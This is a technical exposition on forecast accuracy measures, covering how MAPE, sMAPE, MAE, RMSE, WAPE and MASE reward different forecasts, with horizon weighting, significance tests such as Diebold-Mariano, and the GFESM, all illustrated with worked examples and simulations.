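Under symmetric MAPE, the weights that determine the best forecast depend on the forecast itself, so the forecaster generally has to find it by trial and error. The expected error levels off where the weights above and below the forecast balance, but that point can be a maximum. If the actual value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the weights balance at 2, which gives a larger expected error than forecasting either 1 or 4.

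The lognormal case is easy because sAPE depends only on the distance between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual value. Those logarithms have a symmetric distribution with a single peak at μ, so moving the forecast away from exp(μ) in either direction makes the expected score worse. The logarithms of a die's faces are not symmetric around the logarithm of 3.5. A roll of 1 is below 3.5 by a factor of 3.5, while a roll of 6 is above it by a factor of only 1.7. Because sAPE rises more slowly as the distance grows, raising the forecast slightly from 3.5 adds less to the sAPE for the low rolls than it removes for the high rolls.

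sMAPE therefore adds no pull of its own away from the lognormal median. That median is still below the mean, by 39% when σ is 1, so someone who adds up such forecasts to estimate total sales will come out far too low. In a commentary on another variant of sMAPE, Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, recommended simulation as a way to understand what an error measure does in different situations. For sMAPE, which has no shortcut formula, that is sensible advice.

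### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Gneiting ran a simulation to show how badly a mismatched measure can rank forecasters. The quantity to forecast was the daily value of a volatile asset, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normally distributed with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05$$

A large value one day makes a large value more likely the next. The asset is worth 1 on average, but usually much less, with occasional spikes.

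Three forecasters each made 100,000 forecasts, one day ahead. The statistician knows the whole process, including the current variance, and reports the mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist says 5 every day, and the pessimist says 0.05 every day. Gneiting then added a fourth, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge but reports the optimal forecast for whichever measure applies. The average scores were:

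| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error as % of actual | Error as % of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25,800,000% | 97% |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139,600,000% | 87% |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1,400,000% | 1,924% |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 100% | 75% |

Among the first three forecasters, the pessimist has the lowest absolute error and the lowest percentage error, and the optimist has the lowest error as a percentage of the forecast. The statistician ranks first only on squared error, even though he knows everything that can be known about the next day's value and the other two ignore the data.

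The pessimist's lead on absolute error is tiny, and it disappears if the statistician knows the measure in advance and reports the median instead of the mean. The median is 0.455 times the variance, less than half the mean, and reporting it lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86. The pessimist led because the statistician's forecast did not match the measure. MAE ranks the best-informed forecaster first when that forecaster reports medians.

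Absolute percentage error (APE) is harder to defend here. The density of the asset's value rises without limit near zero, so the expected APE is infinite for any positive forecast, and the huge figures in the table would change a good deal if Gneiting ran the simulation again. Mr. Bayes, who knows the process completely, therefore forecasts 0.0000000001 every day and scores 100%. His knowledge gives him no advantage under this measure, because anyone could have made that forecast.

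Gneiting chose an extreme distribution, and the simulation does not show how often real data produce such reversals. Sales of a popular product rarely follow such a distribution, though sales of a spare part may.

### Forecasting zero for intermittent series

In an intermittent series, many values are exactly zero. If more than half of all the values are zero, the median is zero, and forecasting zero in every period gives the lowest expected MAE. Morlidge, in an article reprinted in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, points out that this holds however large the other values are.

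Modern Forecasting gives an example with 150 artificial values. Each period had a 40% chance of demand, which averaged 30 units when it occurred. Over the last 50 periods, a forecast equal to the average of the first 100 values had an MAE of 15.4, against 12.4 for a forecast of zero. But the average had the lower RMSE, at 16.3 against 20.5 for zero.

*Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger test, with 100,000 periods for each type of series. It compares the zero forecast with exponential smoothing, a weighted average that gives recent values the most weight, and with a variant of Croston's method. Croston's method smooths the size of orders and the gap between them separately, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed gap. The table compares the Croston variant with the zero forecast.

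| Periods with demand | Order sizes | MAE, Croston | MAE, zero | MSE, Croston | MSE, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | almost always 1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | almost always 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 20% | very uneven | 1.23 | 0.77 | 6.83 | 7.36 |
| 50% | very uneven | 2.29 | 1.94 | 15.60 | 18.97 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MAE in three cases and ties in the fourth. The tie is expected because when half the values are 0 and half are 1, every forecast between 0 and 1 has the same expected MAE. In all four cases, Croston's method has the lowest MSE and the zero forecast has the highest.

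Prestwich and colleagues nevertheless concluded that MSE was unreliable too. They had taken it as an axiom that Croston's method is better than exponential smoothing, which is better than always forecasting zero. When they simulated demand that came in streaks, exponential smoothing had the lowest MSE, 0.245 against 0.264 for Croston's method. But demand in that series was 0 or 1 with equal frequency, so always forecasting the long-run average of 0.5 would have given an MSE of 0.25. Exponential smoothing did better than that because it picked up the streaks. So MSE probably ranked the methods correctly, and the axiom was probably wrong for that series.

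A zero forecast is of little use to a stock manager, since it implies never ordering the part. The manager may need the mean, to estimate how many parts the firm will use over a year, or a high quantile, to decide how many to keep on the shelf, but MAE rewards forecasting neither.

### Forecasts that add up

The mean has a practical advantage over the other optimal forecasts because means add up. The expected total of two months' sales is always the sum of the two months' expected sales. Medians and the forecasts that MAPE rewards usually do not add up.

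*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates the best forecasts for two series that each have the density $ye^{-y}$. For each series, they are 2 for RMSE, 1.68 for MAE and 0.69 for MAPE. The next table compares the sum of the two best forecasts with the best forecast of the total, which depends on how the series move together.

| Measure | Sum of the two best forecasts | Total, uncorrelated | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
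|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| MAPE | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

The paper is about hierarchies, such as products within a shop and shops within a region, where planners want the forecasts at each level to add up to the forecast for the level above. The same arithmetic applies to the months of a multi-step forecast. Suppose the two series are two months' sales of one product and are uncorrelated. The best forecasts under MAPE are then 0.69 for each month and 2.67 for the two-month total. A buyer who adds up the monthly forecasts to place a single order will get 1.38, which is about half the best forecast of the total and about a third of expected sales.

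### Incentives to forecast low or high

The bias can come from the forecasters or from the process of choosing between them. McKenzie (2011), in *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, used a simple theoretical model to show that forecasters whose losses depend on percentage errors may lower their predictions. According to the SAS post, the likely result for a company is too little stock and poor customer service.

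For a lognormal quantity with σ = 0.3, about two-thirds of outcomes lie between 26% below the median and 35% above it. A forecaster who switches from the mean to the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE lowers every forecast by about 13%. That reduction is large enough to cause shortages but would not look obviously wrong on a chart.

MAPE can also introduce a bias when a company uses it to choose a forecasting method. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) reports that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that practitioners generally don't know this. If a company tries ten methods, none designed to forecast low, and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE, it will tend to keep one that forecasts too low.

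In *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, Jose (2017) found this when comparing ways of combining several analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Methods that always gave a lower figure than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors. When the error was divided by the forecast instead, methods that always gave a higher figure ranked higher. The first type of measure therefore rewards low forecasts and the second rewards high ones, as in the die example, where the optimal forecasts are 2 and 5.

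### Announcing the measure or naming the target

Gneiting proposes two remedies. An organisation can announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can work out the optimal forecast for it, as Mr. Bayes does. Or it can ask for a specific feature of the predictive distribution, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and use a measure that rewards reporting it. Gneiting calls a measure consistent for a feature if reporting that feature gives an expected score at least as good as reporting anything else, whatever the predictive distribution.

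Announcing the measure makes the contest fair, but the forecasts will only be useful if the measure reflects the consequences of errors. A company that announces MAPE encourages its forecasters to forecast low. Naming the feature to forecast makes the organisation responsible for working out what it needs, which is usually the better arrangement. Rostami-Tabar also recommends starting from the decision, deducing which feature it requires, choosing a measure that rewards that feature, and only then building a model.

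Some features of a distribution have no consistent error measure. Financial firms often want conditional value-at-risk, the average loss on their worst days (for example, the worst 5%). Gneiting proved that no error measure has an expected value that is minimized by reporting this number, so firms cannot rank forecasts of it by average score, as they can for means and quantiles.

Rostami-Tabar also wants the measure used to fit the model to match the one used to judge it. Modern Forecasting agrees that a matched model will probably score better, but says the forecasting problem should determine the measure, however the model was fitted. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a model that produces a whole predictive distribution can supply either a mean or a median. With lognormal errors, for instance, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2).

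### Judging one forecast by several measures

Fildes and Goodwin advise organisations to use several measures of accuracy. Gneiting accepts this on condition that all of them reward the same feature. Someone who wants the mean could use squared error together with a measure called QLIKE, which for positive values is:

$$\frac{y}{c} - \ln\frac{y}{c} - 1$$

QLIKE has no units, but its optimal forecast is also the mean. Someone who wants the median could use both the absolute error of the values and the absolute error of their logarithms.

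RMSE and MAPE do not meet the condition. Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to compare its population estimates with the 2010 census on five measures, including these two. Gneiting writes that the bureau's scientists faced "an impossible task" if they hoped to minimise both with one set of estimates. Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, draws the stricter conclusion that one forecast should not be judged by several measures that reward different things. A forecast that is optimal for one will look mediocre on another, and the poor score is not evidence about the forecaster's skill.

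Many firms need a single forecast. A planning system may have only one field for next month's sales, which the buyers, the accountants and the warehouse all read. A forecast that does tolerably on every measure may serve them better than one that is optimal on one measure and terrible on the rest. For the die, a forecast of 3 has the lowest possible MAE, an RMSE 4% above the minimum, an sMAPE 1.3 percentage points above it and a MAPE 9 percentage points above it. For the lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the median does nearly as well on RMSE, MAE and sMAPE, but its MAPE is 113%, while the minimum is 68%.

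The compromise works when uncertainty is moderate, which may partly explain why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* found only small discrepancies between measures in a large set of real comparisons. It works badly for very skewed or intermittent series. It also makes the results of any contest harder to interpret, because a forecaster who aims for the middle can beat a better-informed one who aimed for the mean. Gneiting suggested letting competition entrants submit a different forecast for each measure, which avoids this problem. A firm could do the same by storing a mean for the accountants and a high quantile for the warehouse, which would take one more field in the planning system.

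## Averaging over the steps of the horizon

The formulas for RMSE, MAPE and sMAPE combine the errors from H steps into one figure and give each step equal weight. But the later steps usually have larger errors, so they tend to dominate the result.

### How errors grow with the step

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change. Let the changes be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best forecast for every step is then the last known value, and the error at step h is the sum of the h changes since the origin. The variances of independent changes add up, so:

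$$\text{RMSE}_h = \sigma\sqrt{h}$$

*Prediction intervals*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, gives the same formula for the naïve forecast. Over 12 steps, the average squared error is σ²(1 + 2 + … + 12)/12 = 6.5σ², so the pooled RMSE is 2.55σ. The last six steps account for 73% of the total squared error (57/78), and step 1 accounts for 1.3%. Eliminating the error at step 1 would reduce the pooled RMSE by only 0.6%, slightly less than cutting the errors at the last six steps by 1% would.

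Errors level off when the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay the same over time. The simplest example is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous value's distance from the mean μ:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

The best forecast at step h is μ + φ^h(y_T − μ), which moves towards the mean as h grows. Older shocks fade by a factor of φ each period. Adding up what remains of them gives the error variance in *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model*:

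$$\text{Var}(e_h) = \sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}$$

As h increases, this approaches σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series. The next table compares an AR(1) series with two whose forecast error variance grows without limit, a random walk and a series whose period-to-period changes follow a random walk. The RMSEs are in multiples of σ.

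| Step h | AR(1), φ = 0.8 | Random walk | Changes follow a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.73 | 3.74 |
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.45 | 9.54 |
| 12 | 1.66 | 3.46 | 25.50 |
| Pooled, steps 1 to 12 | 1.54 | 2.55 | 14.04 |
| Squared error from steps 7 to 12 | 58% | 73% | 92% |

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting*, describe the same three patterns, although they say that squared error in the last case grows as h², when it grows roughly as h³. They also point out that the ranking of two methods by squared error can change as h increases. In large samples, this happens only if at least one of the models is misspecified, as is usual in practice.

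At long steps, a forecast of a stationary series may be no better than the series' own average. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, developed tests for the step at which this happens. They used an average of several forecasts with a reputation for accuracy and found that, on average across the countries they studied, GDP growth was predictable only up to two quarters ahead. Including steps beyond that point adds large errors to a pooled RMSE but does little to help identify the better forecaster.

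An average over the horizon can hide a change in ranking between steps. In *ModelRadar*, Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) compared 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series, forecasting 12 months or 4 quarters ahead. The neural network NHITS had the lowest sMAPE overall and at the last step. At the first step, however, two much older methods beat every neural network: ETS, a form of exponential smoothing, and Theta, which combines exponential smoothing with a long-term trend. A shop that reorders every month and needs only the first step would have chosen the wrong method from the overall average. The test used a single forecast origin per series. Its "last step" also mixes step 12 for monthly data with step 4 for quarterly data, so the results do not show at which step NHITS takes the lead.

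### Choosing the weights

An analyst can give the steps different weights, $w_1$ to $w_H$, that add up to 1:

$$\text{Weighted MSE} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\,\text{MSE}_h$$

For a random walk, weights proportional to 1/h make every step contribute the same amount. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, mentions equal weights, weights that decline with h, and weights based on how much the difference between two methods varies at each step. The last kind makes a real difference easier to detect, but it doesn't reflect how much an error matters to the user.

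The decision that the forecast supports is a better guide to how much weight each step should get. A manufacturer who waits three months for parts and can't change the order in the meantime needs good forecasts for steps 1 to 3 of a monthly forecast, so step 12 should get no weight. A firm deciding whether to build a warehouse may care only about the later steps.

For the product being withdrawn from sale, A had the lower MAE with equal weights. B has the lower MAE if the first two months together get less than 25% of the weight and the two months within each half of the horizon count equally. The manager deciding on shelf space for the final weeks might well choose such weights, but should do so before seeing the errors, because afterwards it is easy to find weights that favour either forecaster.

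### The order of averaging

A forecast window is one origin and the H periods after it. If a method has an RMSE of 2 in one window and 10 in another, pooling the squared errors gives √((4 + 100)/2) = 7.21, while averaging the two RMSEs gives 6. The pooled figure is never lower than the average, because its square (here 52) equals the square of the average RMSE (36) plus the variance of the RMSEs (16).

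The order can also change which method scores better. A second method with an RMSE of 7 in both windows has a lower pooled RMSE than the first (7 against 7.21) but a higher average RMSE (7 against 6), because pooling gives more weight to the first method's one bad window.

Another method is to take the root at each step and then average over the steps. For 12 steps of a random walk, this gives 2.44σ instead of 2.55σ, and the last six steps account for 63% of the total instead of 73%. A paper that reports only "RMSE over 12 months" may have used any of these methods.

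MAPE has no square root, so the order of averaging makes no difference as long as each group contains the same number of errors. Often the numbers differ. Suppose an analyst keeps the last six months for testing and moves the origin forward one month at a time. The test then contains six errors at step 1, five at step 2, and so on down to one at step 6. If the APE is 10% at step 1 and rises by 10 points with each step, averaging all 21 errors gives a MAPE of 26.7%, while averaging within each step first gives 35%. The first method gives step 1 a weight of 29% and step 6 a weight of 5%, and probably nobody chose those weights. Dropping months with zero sales also makes the counts unequal.

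### Percentage errors when the series has a trend or season

When the actual values rise along the horizon, percentage errors can fall while the errors in units grow. For example, suppose sales of a new product double every month:

| Step h | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 170 | 30 | 15% |
| 3 | 400 | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 720 | 80 | 10% |

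The factory is 80 units short in the fourth month and only 20 short in the first, yet a chart of APE by step would make the fourth month look like the best predicted. The product being withdrawn from sale showed the opposite pattern. Armstrong and Collopy list the amount of change over the horizon, along with scale and outliers, among the issues to consider when choosing an error measure.

Seasons have a similar effect. If a swimwear shop forecasts from March, step 4 is July, when sales are high and percentage errors tend to be low. With only one origin, a low MAPE at step 4 could reflect either skill at forecasting four months ahead or July's high sales. Using twelve origins, one for each calendar month, separates the two effects because every step then covers each month once.

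### MAPE's pull towards low forecasts

Suppose the logarithm of sales follows a random walk with σ = 0.2, and the last known value of sales is 1. The log of sales at step h then has mean 0 and variance 0.04h. By the earlier formulas for lognormal values, the optimal forecasts are exp(−0.04h) for MAPE, 1 (the median) for MAE and sMAPE, and exp(0.02h) for RMSE, so the best forecast for MAPE falls further below the median with each step.

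| Step h | Best for MAPE | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.27 |

At step 1, the three forecasts are within about 6% of each other. By step 12, the mean is about twice the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE. The MAPE forecasts fall by 4% a month, although sales are as likely to rise as to fall. A buyer who adds up the twelve MAPE forecasts to plan the year gets 9.3, while expected sales are 13.7.

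The reduction in MAPE from forecasting low also grows with the horizon. At step 1, switching from the median to the MAPE-optimal forecast reduces the expected APE only from 16.2% to 15.9%. At step 12, it falls from 65% to 51%. A company that uses MAPE to choose methods is therefore more likely to pick one that forecasts too low for long-range plans than for next month's orders. For a steadier series with σ = 0.05, the MAPE-optimal forecast at step 12 is still 0.97, close to the mean of 1.02.

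### Levels, changes and a determinant

Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, objected that RMSE can rank forecasts differently for levels than for changes. Suppose the last known value is 100 and the next two are 110 and 120. One forecast is 105 and 115, and the other is 110 and 126. The second forecast has the lower RMSE for levels (4.2 against 5.0), but the first has the lower RMSE for changes from one step to the next (3.5 against 4.2).

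| Forecast | Errors in levels | RMSE, levels | Errors in changes | RMSE, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105, 115 | 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5, 0 | 3.5 |
| 110, 126 | 0, −6 | 4.2 | 0, −6 | 4.2 |

The second forecast wins on levels and the first wins on changes. The error in the second change is $e_2 - e_1$, and its square contains the product of the two errors:

$$(e_2-e_1)^2 = e_1^2 + e_2^2 - 2e_1e_2$$

The RMSE of the levels does not include the product of the errors at two different steps. In the forecast change between those steps, errors in the same direction partly cancel, while errors in opposite directions add up.

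With a horizon of one step, the ranking cannot flip. The forecaster already knows the last value, so subtracting it from both the actual value and the forecast does not change the error.

Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that gives the same ranking either way, the generalized forecast error second moment (GFESM). For one series and two steps, with each average taken over all the origins, it is:

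$$\text{GFESM} = \overline{e_1^2}\;\overline{e_2^2} - \left(\overline{e_1e_2}\right)^2$$

For a forecast of H steps, the GFESM is the determinant of an H × H matrix with the average squared errors on its diagonal and the average products of errors from different steps elsewhere. Replacing $e_2$ with $e_2 - e_1$ subtracts the matrix's first row from its second, and then does the same with the columns, which doesn't alter the determinant. For example, if the errors are 5 and 5 from one origin and 5 and −5 from another, the GFESM is 625 for both levels and changes.

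With a single origin, the GFESM is always zero, so it cannot rank the two forecasts in the table. *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations* (Hendry and Martinez, 2016) explains that this happens whenever the number of variables times the number of steps exceeds the number of origins. A 12-step comparison therefore needs at least 12 origins for one series and 60 for five. Even with just enough origins, the estimate tends to be too low.

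Hendry and Martinez tried to fix the measure with a method that uses part of the sample to find the combinations of errors that vary independently, and the rest to estimate how much each combination varies. In simulations with two variables, four steps and only six origins, the true value was 1.21 and the usual estimate was zero. The new method averaged 1.09 when it used a fifth of the sample to find the combinations, but only 0.35 with half and 0.02 with four-fifths. The method can help, but a user with real data does not know the true value, so has no easy way to tell which split is best.

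Another criticism is that the GFESM gives too much weight to step 1. For a random walk, the average squared errors at steps 1 and 2 are σ² and 2σ², and the average product of the two errors is σ², so the determinant is 2σ⁴ − σ⁴ = σ⁴. The second step adds no information beyond the one-step error. Hendry and Martinez reply that this holds only when the forecaster knows the true model, and that the ordinary sum of squared errors then also depends only on the one-step errors. That is a fair answer, since forecasters hardly ever know the true model.

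Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *Correspondence on the selection of error measures for comparisons among forecasting methods*, rejected the proposal for broader reasons. They argued that an unchanging ranking is only one of several things a good measure needs, and that the simulation in the 1993 paper had no obvious connection to real data. They also cited earlier studies as evidence that squared error was a poor basis for comparing methods.

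The first objection is the most convincing, because few managers could relate a determinant to the cost of an error. The third is weaker, because much of the evidence against squared error came from averaging it over series with different units, whereas changing the units of one series multiplies every method's GFESM by the same factor. Outliers remain a problem, since the GFESM consists of squares and products of errors.

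Most users can avoid the issue by deciding whether they need accurate levels or accurate changes. A warehouse manager, for example, needs accurate levels because the warehouse has to hold the actual number of crates.

### Overlapping errors

Errors from successive origins are correlated when forecasts are made more than one step ahead. If sales follow a random walk, the error of the forecast made in May for July includes the changes in June and July, and the error of the forecast made in June for August includes the changes in July and August. An unexpected change in July therefore affects both errors.

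Two successive h-step errors generally share h − 1 one-step changes in the series. For a random walk, their correlation is (h − 1)/h, which is 0.50 at step 2 and 0.92 at step 12. Ten years of monthly forecasts provide 120 errors at step 12, but bias can be estimated from them only about as precisely as from 10 independent errors.

This matters for significance tests, which estimate how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise by chance if two methods were equally accurate. The most common is the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995. For each of P origins, the analyst subtracts one method's squared error from the other's to get a difference $d_t$, then calculates:

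$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{P}\;\bar{d}}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differences j origins apart. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Leaving out the covariances would usually make $\hat\sigma$ too small, so the test would find a significant difference too often.

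Including them is not enough when the sample is short, because the test has to estimate h − 1 covariances from few data. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated pairs of equally accurate methods with 75 errors each. A sound test at the 5% level should wrongly declare a difference in 5% of cases. The actual rates were:

| Version of the test | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
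| With a 1997 small-sample correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Fixed-b | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

The fixed-b version uses covariances over a longer span and raises the threshold for the test statistic to allow for the error in estimating them. With 75 forecast errors, the threshold is about 2.44 instead of 1.96. With 1,000, the original test's rate at step 12 fell to 4.0%.

In the same simulations, real differences were hard to detect at long steps. After Shin and Schor corrected for false alarms, each version in the table detected a real difference at step 12 only about 7% of the time with 75 errors, but more than 60% of the time with 1,000 errors. A non-significant result at step 12 in a short test is therefore poor evidence that two methods are equally good.

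*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) compares machine-learning forecasts of inflation with a traditional economic model. It still applies the 1997 correction, using samples of 204 to 208 errors and allowing for correlation between errors up to h − 1 origins apart. The correction should work better on samples of that size than on Shin and Schor's short ones.

### Testing all the steps together

Testing each step separately often gives confusing results. Quaedvlieg compared two ways of forecasting the earnings of production workers 2 to 24 months ahead. An iterated forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly, and a direct forecast uses a separate model for each step. Direct forecasts were more accurate at most steps, but only six of the 23 differences were significant, and iterated forecasts were more accurate at six of the other 17 steps. With so many tests, the worse method is likely to appear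 more accurate at some step by chance.

Quaedvlieg proposed two joint tests. The first checks whether a method has the lower average loss over the horizon for a given set of weights, and the second checks whether it has the lower loss at every step. The first amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test on the weighted average of the loss differences, which ordinary software can run.

*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averages the differences over eight steps for each of 33 years, using forecasts of annual GDP growth and inflation. For inflation, all four versions of the test give p-values below 0.5%. For GDP, three give p-values of around 5% and the fourth gives 19.2%. Averaging avoids contradictory results from different steps, but the result can still depend on how the test handles a short sample.

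The second test turned out to be faulty. It compares the smallest of the H Diebold–Mariano statistics with a threshold calculated by assuming that the methods are equally accurate at every step. The smallest of many statistics is usually low, so this threshold is also low and can even be negative. But if a method ties at one step and wins easily at all the others, the smallest statistic comes from the tied step and exceeds the threshold far more than 5% of the time.

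In *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023) proved this and showed that the right threshold is the ordinary one-sided value, 1.645 at the 5% level, so a method has to win significantly at each step on its own. They concluded that Quaedvlieg's findings of one method winning at every step were statistically invalid, and they published the corrected test in a journal in January 2026. The test is very demanding, particularly at long steps, where real differences are hard to detect, so failing it is only weak evidence against a method.

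Adding more steps can make a joint test less sensitive. In one of Quaedvlieg's simulations, the gap between the methods stayed the same at every step while its variability grew. The every-step test detected the better method less than half as often with 20 steps as with one.

A method may also be better only for a while. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) introduces a test that searches all steps and all stretches of time for cases where one method outperforms another. The test adjusts for the number of combinations it searches and for the correlation between steps, and it works for stretches as short as 6 to 12 months. A positive result shows only that a method did better at some step for some period, and a firm needs to know much more than that before adopting it for every step.

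### What to report

A short table of errors by step answers many of these questions. Shin and Schor give one for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects forecasts of the US economy. The figures below are for output growth from 1985 to 2007. Step 1 is the quarter of the survey, because the last known value is for the quarter before. The last two columns show the survey's RMSE divided by the RMSE of a no-change forecast and of a simple autoregression, respectively, at the same step.

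| Step h | Survey RMSE | Relative to no change | Relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Pooled over the five steps, the survey's RMSE is 1.68, about 6% below the autoregression's. The table shows that most of this advantage comes from the first quarter, the only one in which the difference was significant. After the second quarter, the survey was barely better than the autoregression. Comparing methods at the same step also accounts for the growth of errors along the horizon, which MASE and RMSSE do not do because they divide by a one-step error.

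For a long horizon, an analyst can group the steps, for example into months 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 12. The table should state how many errors go into each row. If readers also need a single figure, the analyst should give the weights and the order of averaging, for example "squared errors averaged over 26 origins at each step, then over 12 steps with equal weights, with the root taken last."

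## Measures proposed in their place

MAPE divides each error by the actual value for the same month, so one small value can greatly inflate the average. Most proposed substitutes use a steadier divisor, such as total sales over the horizon, the typical change in past sales, or the average error of a benchmark forecast.

For one series and one set of future months, each of these divisors is a single number, the same for A and B, so it cannot change which forecast has the lower score. The choice of divisor matters when people interpret a score on its own or average scores over several series.

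### WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the errors and the actual values separately, then divides once:

$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e_h|}{\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{T+h}|}$$

The absolute errors total 21 units for A and 31 for B, and the shop sold 162 units, so WAPE is 13.0% for A and 19.1% for B. WAPE is also called the MAD/Mean ratio, because it equals the mean absolute error divided by the mean actual value. Kolassa and Schütz (2007) explain in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE* that it is an average of the ordinary percentage errors, weighted by the actual values. A's 100% error in the last month therefore gets a weight of only 2/162.

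If the shop sells nothing in the fourth month and the forecasts stay at 4 and 2, WAPE is 14.4% for A and 20.6% for B, whereas MAPE is undefined. WAPE is undefined only if every actual value in the horizon is zero, which can happen for a spare part over a short horizon. WAPE also corrects MAPE's ranking of the toy shop forecasts. The forecast that missed December by 300 toys has a WAPE of 19.4%, against 3.5% for the one that missed each of the other months by 5.

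The drawback of WAPE is that large values dominate it. Suppose a retailer sells 10,000 units of one product, with a forecast error of 5%, and 10 units each of 100 other products, with an error of 50% on each. WAPE for the whole range is 9.1%, although the forecasts for all but one of the products are poor. Averaging the WAPEs of the 101 products gives 49.6%. WAPE for the whole range may suit someone planning warehouse space, but the average is a better guide to how often customers will find a product out of stock.

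Averaging over products also brings back some of MAPE's faults. With a one-step horizon, a product's WAPE is its APE, so the average is a MAPE and favours low forecasts. This bias weakens as the horizon gets longer. For the die, the best constant forecast rises from 2 with one roll per horizon to 3, one of the medians, with two.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a trend or a sudden change within the horizon distorts WAPE too. A's error of 10 units in the first month adds 6.2 percentage points to its WAPE. If sales had stayed at 100 for all four months, the same error would have added 2.5 points. Dividing by average past sales instead doesn't help when the level has changed. The shop used to sell an average of 93.4 units a month, and on that basis A's average error is only 5.6%.

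Like MAE, WAPE tends to favour a forecast of zero for intermittent series. If a part sells one unit in 20% of weeks, always forecasting zero gives a WAPE of 100%, while forecasting the mean of 0.2 gives 160%.

### MASE and RMSSE

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. It divides MAE by the average size of the past changes from one period to the next, which is also the average one-step error of the naïve forecast on the past data. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squares:

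$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\overline{|d|}} \qquad\qquad \text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}}{\overline{d^2}}}$$

Here $d$ is the change from one past period to the next, and the bars denote averages over all T − 1 past changes.

In the example, past sales of 80, 95, 90, 104 and 98 changed by 15, 5, 14 and 6 units, which is 10 on average. MASE is therefore 0.53 for A and 0.78 for B. The root mean square of the changes is 10.98, which gives an RMSSE of 0.55 for A and 1.02 for B. For a seasonal series, analysts usually use the value from the same season a year earlier as the benchmark, instead of the previous period's value. Scores that use different benchmarks are not comparable.

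MASE and RMSSE have no units, and neither divides by the values being forecast, so zeros and negative values in the forecast period cause no problems. Choosing between them is much like choosing between MAE and RMSE, so RMSSE is safer for intermittent series.

Hyndman and Koehler demonstrated the advantage of MASE on the Disney share returns, the lubricant sales and series N0472 from the M3 competition. They applied four simple methods to each series: the historical mean, the naïve forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend. They then tabulated measures that earlier authors had recommended for comparing forecasts across series, including versions of MAPE and sMAPE and errors relative to the naïve forecast. Many of the results were infinite or undefined, and only MASE was usable on all three series.

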